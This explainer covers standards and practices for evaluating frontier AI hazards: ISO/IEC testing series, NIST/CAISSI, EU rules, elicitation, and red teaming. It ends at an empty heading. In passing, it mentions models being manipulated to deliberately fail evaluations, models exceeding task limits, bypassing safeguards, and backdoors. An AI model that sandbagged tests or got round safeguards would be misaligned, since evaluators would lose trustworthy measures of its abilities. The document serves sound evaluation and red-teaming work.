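# Formal standards for evaluating frontier AI hazards: the work of ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and NIST, and the role of the EU AI Act

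## What standards are, who writes them, and what a frontier hazard evaluation measures

Formal standards for evaluating frontier AI hazards are documents in which recognised bodies set out how to test whether a frontier AI model can, or would, contribute to severe harm, such as weapons development, a cyberattack or loss of human control. A frontier model is one at or near the level of the best models of the day. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write worldwide AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, work through a joint committee, JTC 21. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, publishes voluntary guidance. Some governments also run institutes that test models, chiefly the British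 AI Security Institute and a centre inside NIST.

### Standard and consensus

The formal definition of a standard comes from *Guide 2*, the general vocabulary that ISO/IEC (2004) issued and confirmed again in a review that ended in February 2026. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from the Croatian standards body HZN, defines a standard in full as a document that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results, for common and repeated use, with the aim of the best degree of order in a given context. The document must also be established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. A note adds that standards should rest on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience".

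That note is hard to follow for AI hazards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, judged the science too new for an independent test to certify a model as safe. The institute's methods have had time to mature since, but a standards committee still has only a few years of results to consolidate.

The definition also excludes several documents that people in AI loosely call standards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others have safety frameworks, which are company policies that tie extra safeguards to given levels of dangerous capability. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five of these with international risk-management standards. It found that the frameworks were more agile and more specific about frontier risks, but often didn't define risk or explain why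 a threshold was set where it was. The frameworks are not standards, because a single company writes and approves each one. A NIST guideline comes closer, because a recognised body approves it after public comment, but nobody has to establish that the commenters agree. Under HZN's glossary, a code of practice is a document that recommends practices, and it may be a standard, part of one, or independent of any. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is independent of any standard.

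Consensus requires less than unanimity. The *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), the rulebook for ISO and IEC committees, repeats the Guide 2 wording, which defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", reached through a process that tries to consider every party's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. The committee's leaders decide, case by case, who the concerned interests are and whether an important part of them objects. If so, the leaders must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but they need not succeed. The objector can appeal but has no veto.

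Suppose sixty experts draft a test for dangerous cyber skills, and the four who work at companies that train frontier models continue to oppose one clause. They are a small minority of the group, but they may be nearly all of its members who have ever run such a test on an unreleased model. The rules let the committee's leaders decide which of those proportions matters.

### Four kinds of document

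An AI standard may deal with a company, a procedure, a list of properties or a measurement. These four kinds of standard are easy to confuse because their covers look alike.

A management-system standard governs how an organisation runs its processes as a whole. The AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, and Ziosi and colleagues explain that risk management is only one component of it. An auditor checking a company against this standard looks at policies, responsibilities and records. A process standard sets out the steps of one activity. ISO/IEC 23894 does this for AI risk management, where the steps are to identify the risks, analyse them, evaluate them against criteria and treat them.

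A quality model names and defines the properties by which to judge a product. ISO/IEC 25059, from 2023, is the one for AI systems, and adds properties such as robustness and user controllability to an older list for ordinary software. A test method gives the evaluator a procedure and a way to compute the result. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, covers classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as spam and not spam, and specifies how to measure and report their performance. (The letters TS mark a Technical Specification, which needs a lower level of agreement than a full standard.)

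The distinction matters when a developer advertises conformity. Two companies could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 and follow every step of ISO/IEC 23894, yet test their models for bioweapons knowledge with entirely different methods. Their results would be comparable only if both used the same standard test method.

### SC 42, JTC 21 and NIST

ISO and IEC set up SC 42 in 2017 under JTC 1, their joint committee for information technology, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. Its members are countries, each with one vote cast by its national standards body. A national body can join as a participating member, with a duty to vote and contribute, or as an observer. Experts write the text in working groups, where those appointed by a participating member act in a personal capacity and not as its delegates. The national bodies then vote on the drafts. A draft passes if two-thirds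 of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count. Every national body may vote on these drafts, even one that never joined the subcommittee, so countries that are not participating members can cause a draft to fail. For example, if participating members vote 23 to 7 and no one else votes, the draft passes. If ten other countries also vote, four of them against, it fails because 11 of the 40 votes are negative, which is more than a quarter.

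JTC 21 works in a similar way for its participants. CEN and CENELEC created it in 2021, Danish Standards runs the secretariat, and experts come through the national standards bodies of the EU countries and several neighbours, including Britain. But larger countries' votes carry more weight in the final vote on a European Standard, and once it passes, every member must adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. JTC 21 can adopt an SC 42 text where one fits. Its main job is to write the standards that the European Commission requested in support of the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. Those standards can acquire a legal effect that an ISO/IEC standard does not have by itself.

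NIST staff write a draft, invite comments and decide what to do with them; the agency has no member countries and holds no ballots. One such draft, NIST AI 800-2, deals with automated benchmark tests of language models and was open for comment until 31 March 2026 (Smith, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, 2026). NIST opened another for comment on 24 November, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI help than without it. NIST guidance is voluntary, but it can later become mandatory. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* gives the example of SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal procurement rules now impose on contractors. NIST staff also take part in the formal committees, so a NIST guideline can be used in drafting an international standard.

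### CAISSI and its three names

The centre inside NIST that tests frontier models began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed within NIST (NIST, 2025). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The wording comes from a September 2026 executive order that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, refers back to the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, so "SI" in a NIST title does not indicate how capable a system is.

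The present mandate, on the page for NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has six parts:

- develop security guidelines with the rest of NIST, and help industry to develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
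- assess how American and adversary systems compare, and who is adopting foreign ones;
- look for vulnerabilities, foreign influence, backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems;
- coordinate evaluation methods with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", and work with NIST staff to ensure American dominance of international standards.

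Covert malicious behaviour appears there only in connection with adversaries' systems. The last item makes CAISI an interested party in the standards committees as well as a technical adviser to them.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and said that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The halt seems narrower than the report suggests. The centre's page still carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out in mid-June, and NIST released the uplift draft sixteen days after the report. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* indicates that the halt applies to model assessments, which the administration stopped the centre from publishing in June. The same article points out that neither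 the AI companies nor the rest of the federal government has any legal duty to listen to the centre.

### What a frontier hazard evaluation measures

A frontier hazard evaluation may measure what a model can do, what it tends to do, or whether its safeguards work. These call for different set-ups, and a set-up that suits one can make the results for another unreliable.

Evaluators try to bring out a model's best performance to find out what it can do, so they prefer to test it without safeguards. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and that developers often supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed. The AI Security Institute has used automated question sets, longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent, probing by domain experts, and studies that compare people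 using AI with people using, for example, only a search engine. Much of this testing relies on proxies, because it would be dangerous to test directly whether a model can cause a catastrophe, and someone must then show that the proxies track that ability.

A model's tendencies are how it behaves when nobody is pushing it towards harm. An evaluator might give the model an ordinary task with clear limits and check whether it exceeds them. Heavy coaxing makes the measurement invalid, because the aim is to observe what the model does without it.

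A safeguard test checks whether refusals, filters and monitoring withstand someone trying to get around them. Testers must run it on the model as the public will use it, with every protection switched on.

The three need separate tests because a model can refuse the same request for different reasons. If it declines to break into a practice server, it may not know how, it may know how but be disinclined, or a filter may have blocked the request in a way that a cleverer request would get past. The institute also raises the concern that someone might in future manipulate a system to deliberately fail particular evaluation tasks. The transcript could look the same in all of these cases.

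### Two laboratories and one cyber range

A cyber range is a closed network of computers for practising attack and defence, where a successful break-in harms no one. A small one might have three machines in a row, with a short line of text, the "flag", on the last for an AI agent to find. The AI Security Institute uses many of these capture-the-flag tasks, partly because a computer can check whether the agent found the flag. Two laboratories could test what they both call the same model on identical copies of this range, and one could report that it can find the flag and the other that it cannot, without either making a mistake. To get comparable results, they would need to keep six things the same.

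1. The model version. Developers change models after release, and the institute counts major updates, new tools, further training and longer context among the changes that may call for a new test. One laboratory may have March's public model, the other June's with its filters off.

2. Elicitation, the effort to bring out what the model can do. It includes the wording of prompts, the sampling settings, extra training and ways round safeguards. The institute's own pilot scheme ran from light automated tests, which take a few days, to extensive manual work over several weeks, and even so it said that it was a long way from claiming to reach the ceiling that a motivated attacker could. Elicitation can flatter a model too, if the evaluator tunes the prompts on the same tasks that later serve as the test.

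3. Tools. A model that can only suggest commands in a chat window is a different opponent from one with a command line, a network scanner, a place to keep notes and software that feeds its errors back to it.

4. The number of attempts. Say the model finds the flag one time in five. A laboratory that allows a single attempt will most likely record a failure. One that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success has an 89 per cent chance of recording a success (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

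5. The scoring rule. If the agent takes the first two machines and stalls at the third, it scores nothing under a flag-or-fail rule and two-thirds under a rule that credits each machine. Open-ended written answers are harder still. The institute has experts write marking schemes, lets a language model apply them, and calibrates its marks against those of human experts.

6. The human baseline. Success on the range means one thing if a professional needs twenty minutes and another if she needs two days. The laboratories have to agree on who the humans are, how long they get, whether they may use the internet and whether they have a reason to try hard. If the feared attacker is a beginner, the comparison should be with beginners.

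Some of these six are harder to write into a formal document than others. A clause that requires a laboratory to record its model version, its attempts and its scoring rule will probably remain useful. Elicitation is harder to specify. A clause that prescribes this year's best technique will soon be out of date, while one that asks only for "adequate effort" does not solve the two laboratories' original problem. The question for each of the six is therefore whether a formal document can specify it or can only require evaluators to report it.

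## ISO/IEC standards for testing AI systems and judging their quality

Most of what a tester has to do under SC 42's documents comes from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an older series for ordinary software that ISO and IEC publish with the engineers' association IEEE. Any organisation can use it for any kind of software test. The first part explains the concepts. The second describes test processes at three levels: the organisation's general policy, the management of testing on a project, and the design and running of the tests. The third has templates for documents such as test plans and status reports, and the fourth describes techniques for choosing test cases. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 20246, covers reviews, in which people inspect a document or code without running it.

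One of those techniques, equivalence partitioning, works much better for ordinary software than for a language model. The tester divides the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, then tries a few from each group. If a tax program applies one rate to every income between two thresholds, the tester needs to try only a few incomes in that range. But a language model may refuse a question and then answer it when it is reworded, so nobody can tell beforehand which prompts belong in the same group.

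### Risk-based testing in ISO/IEC TS 42119-2

The 42119 series, *Testing of AI*, adapts these methods to AI. ISO/IEC (2025) published part 2, the overview, as a Technical Specification in November 2025. SC 42 prepared it with SC 7, the subcommittee for software engineering.

In ISO/IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Under part 2, testers shall follow the processes in 29119-2, document their work according to 29119-3, and determine a suitable treatment for the risks that testing can wholly or partly address. They should also identify everyone with a stake in the tests and work with them throughout.

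The approach starts from risk, which part 2 defines as the probability of a negative event combined with its severity. Say a bank wants to test a model that scores loan applications. Its testers would go through these steps:

1. List what could go wrong in the development process, the data, the model, the inputs, the decisions and the outputs.
2. Estimate how likely each problem is and how much harm it would do.
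3. Rank the problems by the two estimates combined.
4. Choose a treatment for each.

If the training data contains few older applicants, the bank might treat that risk by testing whether the data is representative. If the model can change while in use, the bank might test it continuously. Testing cannot treat every risk, and the bank may decide to accept a risk, transfer it to someone else or prepare a contingency plan.

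For AI projects, Part 2 also adds data quality testing and model testing to the usual sequence of software tests, which check single units of code, then the connections between them, then the whole system, and finally whether users accept it. The two added stages typically come between the unit tests and the tests of connections. The team repeats the model tests periodically after release because the data the model processes in use may drift away from its training data.

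A frontier developer could fit its cyber evaluations into this scheme fairly easily. The definition of testing covers discovering a system's properties as well as evaluating them, so a search for unknown abilities counts. But the scheme leaves much of the decision about how thoroughly to test to the developer. One developer may rate the chance of a model-assisted cyberattack as high and spend weeks trying to draw out the model's abilities, while another rates it as low and runs an afternoon of automated questions. Both can conform if they follow the processes and keep the records. The contents list has clauses on data tests, model tests, design techniques and coverage measures, but none on elicitation. Anyone with access to the records should at least be able to see which developer made more effort.

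### Proof and simulation in the draft part 3

Part 3 of the series covers verification and validation. Verification means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation means confirming that it meets the requirements of a particular intended use. The final draft from ISO/IEC (2025) describes ways of doing both that complement testing: formal methods (mathematical proofs about a system), simulation, and "evaluation", narrowly defined to include statistical analysis and benchmarking. The draft went back to the committee in October 2025, and ISO/IEC (2026) has since produced a second final draft.

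Simulation is mainly of use for machines such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, where a trial in the real world could injure someone. Formal methods are more interesting for hazards, because a proof can establish something that no number of tests can. The draft's example is a program that recognises images. The property to prove is that a photograph of a dog still gets the label "dog" if someone makes it slightly lighter or darker. Let α stand for the condition on the input (the picture differs from the original only slightly in brightness), φ for the network's arithmetic, and β for the condition on the output (the label is "dog"). A program called a solver then looks for values that satisfy

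α ∧ φ ∧ ¬β

which means an allowed picture that the network does not label "dog". If the solver finds one, the property is false. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every allowed picture, including all those that nobody tried.

Hazard evaluators would like such a guarantee but are unlikely to get one this way. The draft warns that verifying deep neural networks is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the networks grow. Someone also has to write down α and β. This is easy enough for the brightness of a photograph, but nobody knows how to write a formula for "any prompt that a determined person might think of" or "an answer that would be of real help in making a nerve agent".

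### The quality model ISO/IEC 25059

ISO/IEC 25059 names properties to test for and can also serve as a checklist. According to ISO/IEC (2023), a team can check its own requirements against the standard's quality model for gaps. *ISO/IEC 25059* by arc42, a software-architecture project, counts six additions to the older list, ISO/IEC 25010. One is functional adaptability, which an online guide, also titled *ISO/IEC 25059*, describes as how accurately a system can acquire information from data or from the results of its earlier actions and use it in later predictions. The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 25059:2024* (2024) also includes transparency and intervenability, and places societal and ethical risk mitigation in a separate model for quality in use.

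The 2023 standard also changes the definition of functional correctness. A wrong answer is a bug in ordinary software, but machine learning systems usually give some wrong answers, as arc42 explains, so testers have to measure how often the system is right and how often it is wrong.

ISO and IEC are preparing a second edition of 25059, which is out for enquiry among ISO's members. They also plan to add a set of quality measures to the next edition of 25058, a companion document on how to evaluate the properties.

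Part 2 of the testing series recommends 25010 and 25059 as possible sources for a risk checklist. It also mentions other ways to find risks, but a tester who used only that checklist could easily miss a hazard that doesn't correspond to any quality listed in those standards.

### Stated requirements and unknown upper limits

A quality test checks whether a system meets a requirement. For example, a telephone company may require its assistant to answer 95 per cent of billing questions correctly. The tester only has to draw a fair sample of questions and count the right answers. A hazard evaluation of a model's capabilities tests for an ability that nobody required, and the evaluator wants to know the most that anyone could get the model to do.

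Let *s*(*e*) be the share of attempts at a task that succeed under elicitation method *e*. In a quality test, the requirement specifies a method *e*₀ and a target *t*, and the tester checks whether *s*(*e*₀) ≥ *t*. In a hazard evaluation, the evaluator wants to know whether *s*(*e*) stays below some danger level for every method that a capable attacker might use. Each experiment measures *s*(*e*) for only one method, so the highest value found so far is a lower bound on what the model can do, while the evaluator needs an upper bound.

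If 300 independent attempts all fail, the evaluator can rule out a success rate above 1 per cent with about 95 per cent confidence, since a model with that rate would fail 300 times running only about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But this result applies only to the method tested, and more attempts with that method would not show whether a better prompt found later would succeed.

An evaluator might ask two versions of a model the same 200 difficult questions about growing and handling a dangerous pathogen. If the older version answers 60 correctly and the newer one 140, the newer version is better by the measure of functional correctness. A public-health laboratory that wanted help with these questions would agree, but an official worried about bioweapons would find the same result alarming.

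The requirement could instead be that the model refuse such questions, but this would test only the safeguard. If the newer version refused all 200, it would pass, yet anyone who bypassed the refusals, or stole the model and retrained it, could still get the 140 correct answers. To measure this capability, the evaluator has to remove the safeguard, run the correctness test again and treat a high score as a bad result.

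Much of a quality test, including the question set, the scoring rule and the count of errors, can therefore be reused to evaluate hazards. But the developer's incentive changes. A developer that measures quality wants a high score, and will look for better prompts and tools even if no standard requires it. If a high score would lead to costly safeguards or a delayed release, the same developer has a reason to stop looking early. So a standard for hazard evaluation has to set requirements for this search, known as elicitation, rather than rely on the developer's self-interest.

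The vocabulary of software testing has room for hazards that no stated requirement covers. Part 2 gives security testing as an example of a test type, and a security tester looks for weaknesses that no specification mentions. The definition of functional suitability that arc42 reproduces covers implied needs as well as stated ones, and a need not to help with a massacre is surely implied. But the vocabulary doesn't settle how hard the tester must search for hazards or what an unsuccessful search proves.

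### ISO/IEC 42119-8 and Singapore

Of SC 42's work, part 8 of the testing series comes closest to addressing these questions. It is to cover the quality of "prompt-based text-to-text" systems, which take a written prompt and return written text. The proposal that ISO/IEC members considered in 2025 lists chatbots, summarisation and code generation as examples. According to the proposal, parts 2 and 3 apply to all types of AI and so offer no specific guidance for systems whose output is this hard to predict. Part 8 would provide definitions, requirements and guidance, ways to analyse and interpret results, and good documentation practices.

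The proposal relies mainly on benchmarking, in which the tester scores the system against a target fixed in advance, and red teaming, for which part 8 is to build on part 7 of the same series. It restricts red teaming to attacks through prompts, excluding techniques such as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. It cites government AI institutes as a model for combining the two methods and mentions their joint tests of November 2024 and February 2025.

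Singapore is sponsoring the project, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its enterprise agency, EnterpriseSG, announced on 20 April 2026, the first day of an SC 42 plenary they hosted in Singapore. Their *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) put attendance at more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts, and described part 8 as the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. Ler's *Singapore proposes world's first international standard for GenAI testing* (2026) reported that IMDA's chief executive named three concerns for AI standards in his opening address: that they keep pace with AI, represent everyone, and give more attention to testing.

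The claim to be first needs some qualification. Part 8 is to be a Technical Specification, not a full standard. SC 42 also has a draft on evaluating language-processing systems, ISO/IEC 23282, which sets out how to measure the quality of a system's results. The part 8 proposal acknowledges that 23282 extensively covers quality assessment for the same systems, and says part 8 will refer to that draft and concentrate on the gaps.

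The project began before the April 2026 plenary. The vote on the proposal closed on 10 June 2025, and the German standards body's catalogue lists 12 September 2025 as the start date. In June 2026, ISO/IEC still listed part 8 as an approved work item at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project, with a note that a working group had prepared a draft. The German catalogue showed the same status in July. The national bodies had therefore agreed to write the document but had not yet voted on a finished text.

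Singapore has its own testing documents, and part 8 builds on some of them. The most relevant is an IMDA starter kit for testing language model applications, which sets out five key risks, the tests for each, and how to interpret the results. The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reported in May on a plan to accredit testing firms, using this kit as one of the guidelines for judging their competence. Singapore would presumably gain if the international document resembled the kit, because the firms it accredits would already know the method.

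The same article quotes a founder of one interested firm, Vulcan, who complained that many testers simply run public question sets or generic jailbreak prompts against a client's system. He thought this was a useful start but not enough, because a proper test has to fit the application, its tools and the threats it faces. It is unclear whether part 8 would exclude such testing. According to the proposal, it will describe the concerns to address but won't give quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts. A tester who tries fifty stock jailbreaks and one who spends a month developing new ones might both meet such a requirement.

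### Does part 8 close the gap?

The scope of part 8 defines quality assessment as something that "encompasses safety". This is progress, because a tester who follows the document would have to treat dangerous output as part of the assessment. The proposal also describes red teaming as a search for vulnerabilities, biases and potential for misuse, which would include requests that no customer specified.

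Judging by the proposal, though, part 8's concept of safety leaves out most of a frontier hazard evaluation. The proposal lists false statements, toxic content and misinformation on a large scale, bias, and the disclosure of sensitive data. These are serious problems for a company that deploys a chatbot, but the list doesn't include weapons or loss of control. The stated purpose is to check that identified risks "have been mitigated" and that adequate safeguards are in place, which corresponds to the test of refusals in the pathogen example.

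The restriction to prompts limits the document further. To find out what a thief could do with a stolen model, an evaluator may need to train it further, which is not an attack through prompts. It is less clear whether the restriction to text would exclude the agent on the cyber range. The agent arguably falls within the scope because everything it reads and writes is text, but the danger comes from commands that run on other computers, and none of the proposal's examples works like that. Singapore has addressed agents separately. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that a kit from October 2026 checks which tools an agent used, what data it accessed and what decisions it made.

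The proposal's method is also in tension with its aim of producing results that others can reproduce and compare. It leaves out numerical details such as the number of attempts, which is among the easiest to specify of the six things that the two laboratories must keep the same. Part 8 could still require testers to report these details, which would let readers see why two results differ but would not make the results agree.

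Part 8 therefore looks likely to close the gap for one kind of hazard test, which checks whether a text system's safeguards resist hostile prompts. It does little to establish the upper limit of what the model can do without those safeguards. The working group could still widen the text before the national bodies vote, but it would have to go beyond the scope those bodies approved.

### Risk-management standards and company frameworks

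Even when a dangerous ability has been measured perfectly, someone must still decide how much it matters. ISO/IEC 42001 gives testers little help with this because it covers how an organisation runs. ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management, is more useful. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation setting criteria for judging risks should consider how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, how to keep the measurements consistent, and how to treat risks that combine or follow one another. It should also collect public information about comparable systems on the market.

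In these standards, "risk evaluation" means comparing the results of risk analysis with the criteria to decide whether a risk is acceptable. AI companies use "evaluation" to mean a test run on a model, which belongs to the earlier step of risk analysis. A score on a cyber range is an input to that analysis, and someone still has to use it to judge how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do.

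The Oxford comparison found the companies' safety frameworks weak at this conversion. They mostly describe thresholds as scenarios and rarely link them to a likelihood or severity. It is often unclear whether a given level of danger represents the same risk in one field, such as biology, as in another. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where the limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

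That contrast is somewhat unfair to the AI companies, because aircraft engineers can estimate such a rate from long records of flights and component failures, and nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. The general risk standards call for the conversion but don't prescribe a technique for it. If an agent succeeds in three out of ten capture-the-flag attempts, neither kind of document has a procedure for converting that result into the probability of a real attack on a hospital. The comparison also relies on what companies had published by 2025, and the paper acknowledges that some of the missing reasoning may exist internally.

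In other respects the frameworks went further than the general standards. Microsoft's framework used early signs of a dangerous ability to trigger a deeper assessment, which the general standards rarely do. Several frameworks provided for outside experts or outside testing, and some for reporting serious incidents. Google's called for elicitation, in which evaluators equip the model with extra software and other aids so that the test reflects what people could build with it. Ziosi and colleagues had not seen anything similar in risk-management standards for AI.

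Two older safety documents contain rules that would improve hazard evaluations without any changes to the rules. ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, allows a manufacturer to reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after a systematic study of how the differences could affect hazards. AI companies also decide which tests to run by comparing a model with earlier or similar ones, but according to the Oxford paper, it is unclear whether any company studied the differences in this way. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety in standards generally, calls for evaluating the risk both before and after protective measures. Microsoft's framework did this, but most others did not distinguish the two. An evaluator who followed the Guide with the pathogen questions would report that the newer model gave 140 correct answers without the safeguard and none with it.

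## Writing red teaming into a formal standard

Part 8 of the testing series relies on red teaming, and part 7, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, explains how to do it. Red teaming is structured adversarial testing, in which people or automated tools search for harmful or unintended behaviour. The practice began in the armed forces and came to AI through cybersecurity. Official bodies now use the term for activities that only partly overlap, so a committee must define red teaming before it can write rules for it.

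### What counts as red teaming

NIST's online glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as structured testing that looks for flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. The wording comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order mentioned red teaming eight times, by the count in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), and added that dedicated red teams do most of this work. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the order's definition also said that testers use adversarial methods and that the flaws they look for include harmful or discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour. NIST's glossary keeps only the first sentence of the order's definition, which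 doesn't mention an adversary, so an engineer who works methodically through a list of ordinary bugs would satisfy it.

In *AI Red Teaming*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines red teaming more narrowly, as third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security. CISA treats it as a branch of software testing and advises AI evaluators to build on what that field has learned over more than four decades.

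The EU's Code of Practice lists adversarial testing, such as red teaming, among evaluation methods that also include question sets, simulations and studies of human uplift. Developers that sign the Code may choose among these methods, but the AI Act separately requires providers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial testing. The Code's requirements for qualified staff and enough time apply to model evaluations generally and are not specific to red teaming.

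According to its scope, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* will provide definitions specific to AI and cover every type of AI system. Its editor comes from ETRI, a government-funded South Korean research institute. Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness* gives two examples of what such testing could reveal: that a generative model gives incorrect information, and that people can exploit it by bypassing its protections. A failure can therefore count even without an attack.

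If a developer's own staff spend a month attacking a model before its release, that is red teaming under NIST's definition but not under CISA's, which requires a third party. If an outside contractor buys a list of 5,000 hostile prompts, runs them overnight and counts the refusals, that is a benchmark evaluation, because the prompts and the scoring rule are fixed, but both definitions seem to cover it.

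A harder case is a hospital where nurses have begun to copy an AI assistant's dosage answers without checking them. The assistant makes no more mistakes than its developer said it would, and the danger comes from how the nurses use it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red teaming started as an exercise in critical thinking but has narrowed, in generative AI, to looking for flaws in individual models. On that view, a good red team should notice that the nurses aren't checking the answers, but NIST's definition covers this problem only if someone counts the nurses as part of the "AI system".

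These differences become serious when a law or contract requires red teaming. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that without a common definition such a requirement is wide open to interpretation. The contractor with the overnight list could claim to have met it. CSET also regards red teaming as one phase of testing that can't replace the others.

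### ISO/IEC TS 42119-7

ISO/IEC registered part 7 as a future Technical Specification, at stage 20.00, on 15 April 2025. *Artificial intelligence*, the catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN, assigns it to a joint working group of SC 42 and SC 7, the two subcommittees responsible for part 2. DIN still listed it as an approved work item in late August 2026, so the national bodies had not yet voted on a draft. ETRI also led the work on part 2, which took five years according to Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Establishes International Standard for 'AI Testing'*.

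The scope describes the document as "technology-agnostic guidance", so the same text is meant to apply to testing both loan-scoring models and frontier language models. Guidance this general should remain useful as technology changes, but it can't go into much detail about any particular kind of system.

For example, a developer might want to know whether the public could use its next model to break into company networks.

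The terms come first. If two red teams both report a "severe vulnerability", a reader needs to know whether they mean the same thing.

The document then covers risks, objectives and attack vectors (the routes an attacker could use to reach the system). The developer has to choose the objective carefully, because testing a model's safeguards requires a different set-up from testing its abilities. An outsider who doesn't know the objective could easily mistake the results of one kind of test for those of the other.

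Methods for planning and execution follow, aligned with the 29119 software-testing processes "as appropriate". Planning fits well, since any test plan has to name the people, the system, the resources and the stopping point. Execution fits less well, because a software tester usually writes down each test and its expected result beforehand, while a red teamer chooses each test after reading the model's last reply. But the 29119 series already recognises exploratory testing, in which the tester designs tests while running them. Part 7 could build on that and require the team to keep a log as it works.

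The rest consists of procedures for documenting and reporting findings, and recommendations on fitting red teaming into a system's life cycle. For example, the developer might repeat the exercise when it gives the model new tools.

The scope refers to guidance and recommendations, so the final text may contain few or no sentences with "shall". A company could then truthfully claim to have followed part 7 even if it had skipped the recommendations it found inconvenient. Part 8 may be stricter, because ISO/IEC says it will contain requirements as well as guidance.

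ETSI, the European standards organisation for telecommunications, already has a related standard on AI security, EN 304 223. According to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, it requires security testing before release, expects operators to test again before they deploy a system, and encourages independent testing by people who know AI. HackerOne sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in reading the standard broadly. If its reading is right, ETSI's standard creates a duty to test under adversarial conditions, and part 7 could supply a method for doing so.

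OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, wrote its guide for people who buy red teaming. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) reports that the guide's signs of a good vendor include results that others can reproduce, custom tests that find something new, and human checks on the most serious findings. The guide also warns against vendors that pass off stock jailbreak collections as original work, promise complete coverage, or test only what a model writes when the system can also take actions. Buyers can use these criteria without waiting for part 7, and the working group could borrow several of them.

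### The argument that nobody can standardise red teaming

Some of the resistance to a standard comes from an argument that looks simple:

1. Red teaming is valuable because it finds failures that nobody had listed.
2. A fixed procedure finds only the failures that it lists.
3. A standard is a fixed procedure.
4. So a standard removes what makes red teaming valuable.

Much of the value of red teaming comes from surprises. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* gives a historical reason for thinking so, and OWASP's criteria reward novel findings. Known attacks matter too. Help Net Security points out that chatbots and office assistants tend to fail in familiar ways, and an attacker has every reason to start with what worked elsewhere. After a developer repairs a flaw, somebody should also check that the old attack no longer works, and a plain list is good enough for that.

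The claim about fixed procedures applies to a procedure that lists the attacks to run, but not to one that sets only the conditions for finding them. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* describes red-teaming competitions, in which participants develop new attacks against models and their defences, as a unique way to assess security. The organisers can fix the target, the time limit and the scoring without knowing what the contestants will try, and exploratory testing works the same way.

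A standard's drafters can decide whether it has to be a list of attacks. IAPS, an American think tank, advised NIST to focus its guidelines on desired outcomes rather than specific technical methods (IAPS, 2024). Most of part 7's scope would allow this approach. The main risk is the item "attack vectors", because auditors could start using a list of example attack routes as a checklist.

The argument fails logically, but there is still a good commercial reason to worry that a standard could make red teaming worse, even if it doesn't forbid anyone to do it well. A company that only needs a certificate will tend to buy the cheapest test that earns one. And if the developer knows which attacks are on the list, it can train the model to resist those and leave it weak against others.

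### What a committee can fix

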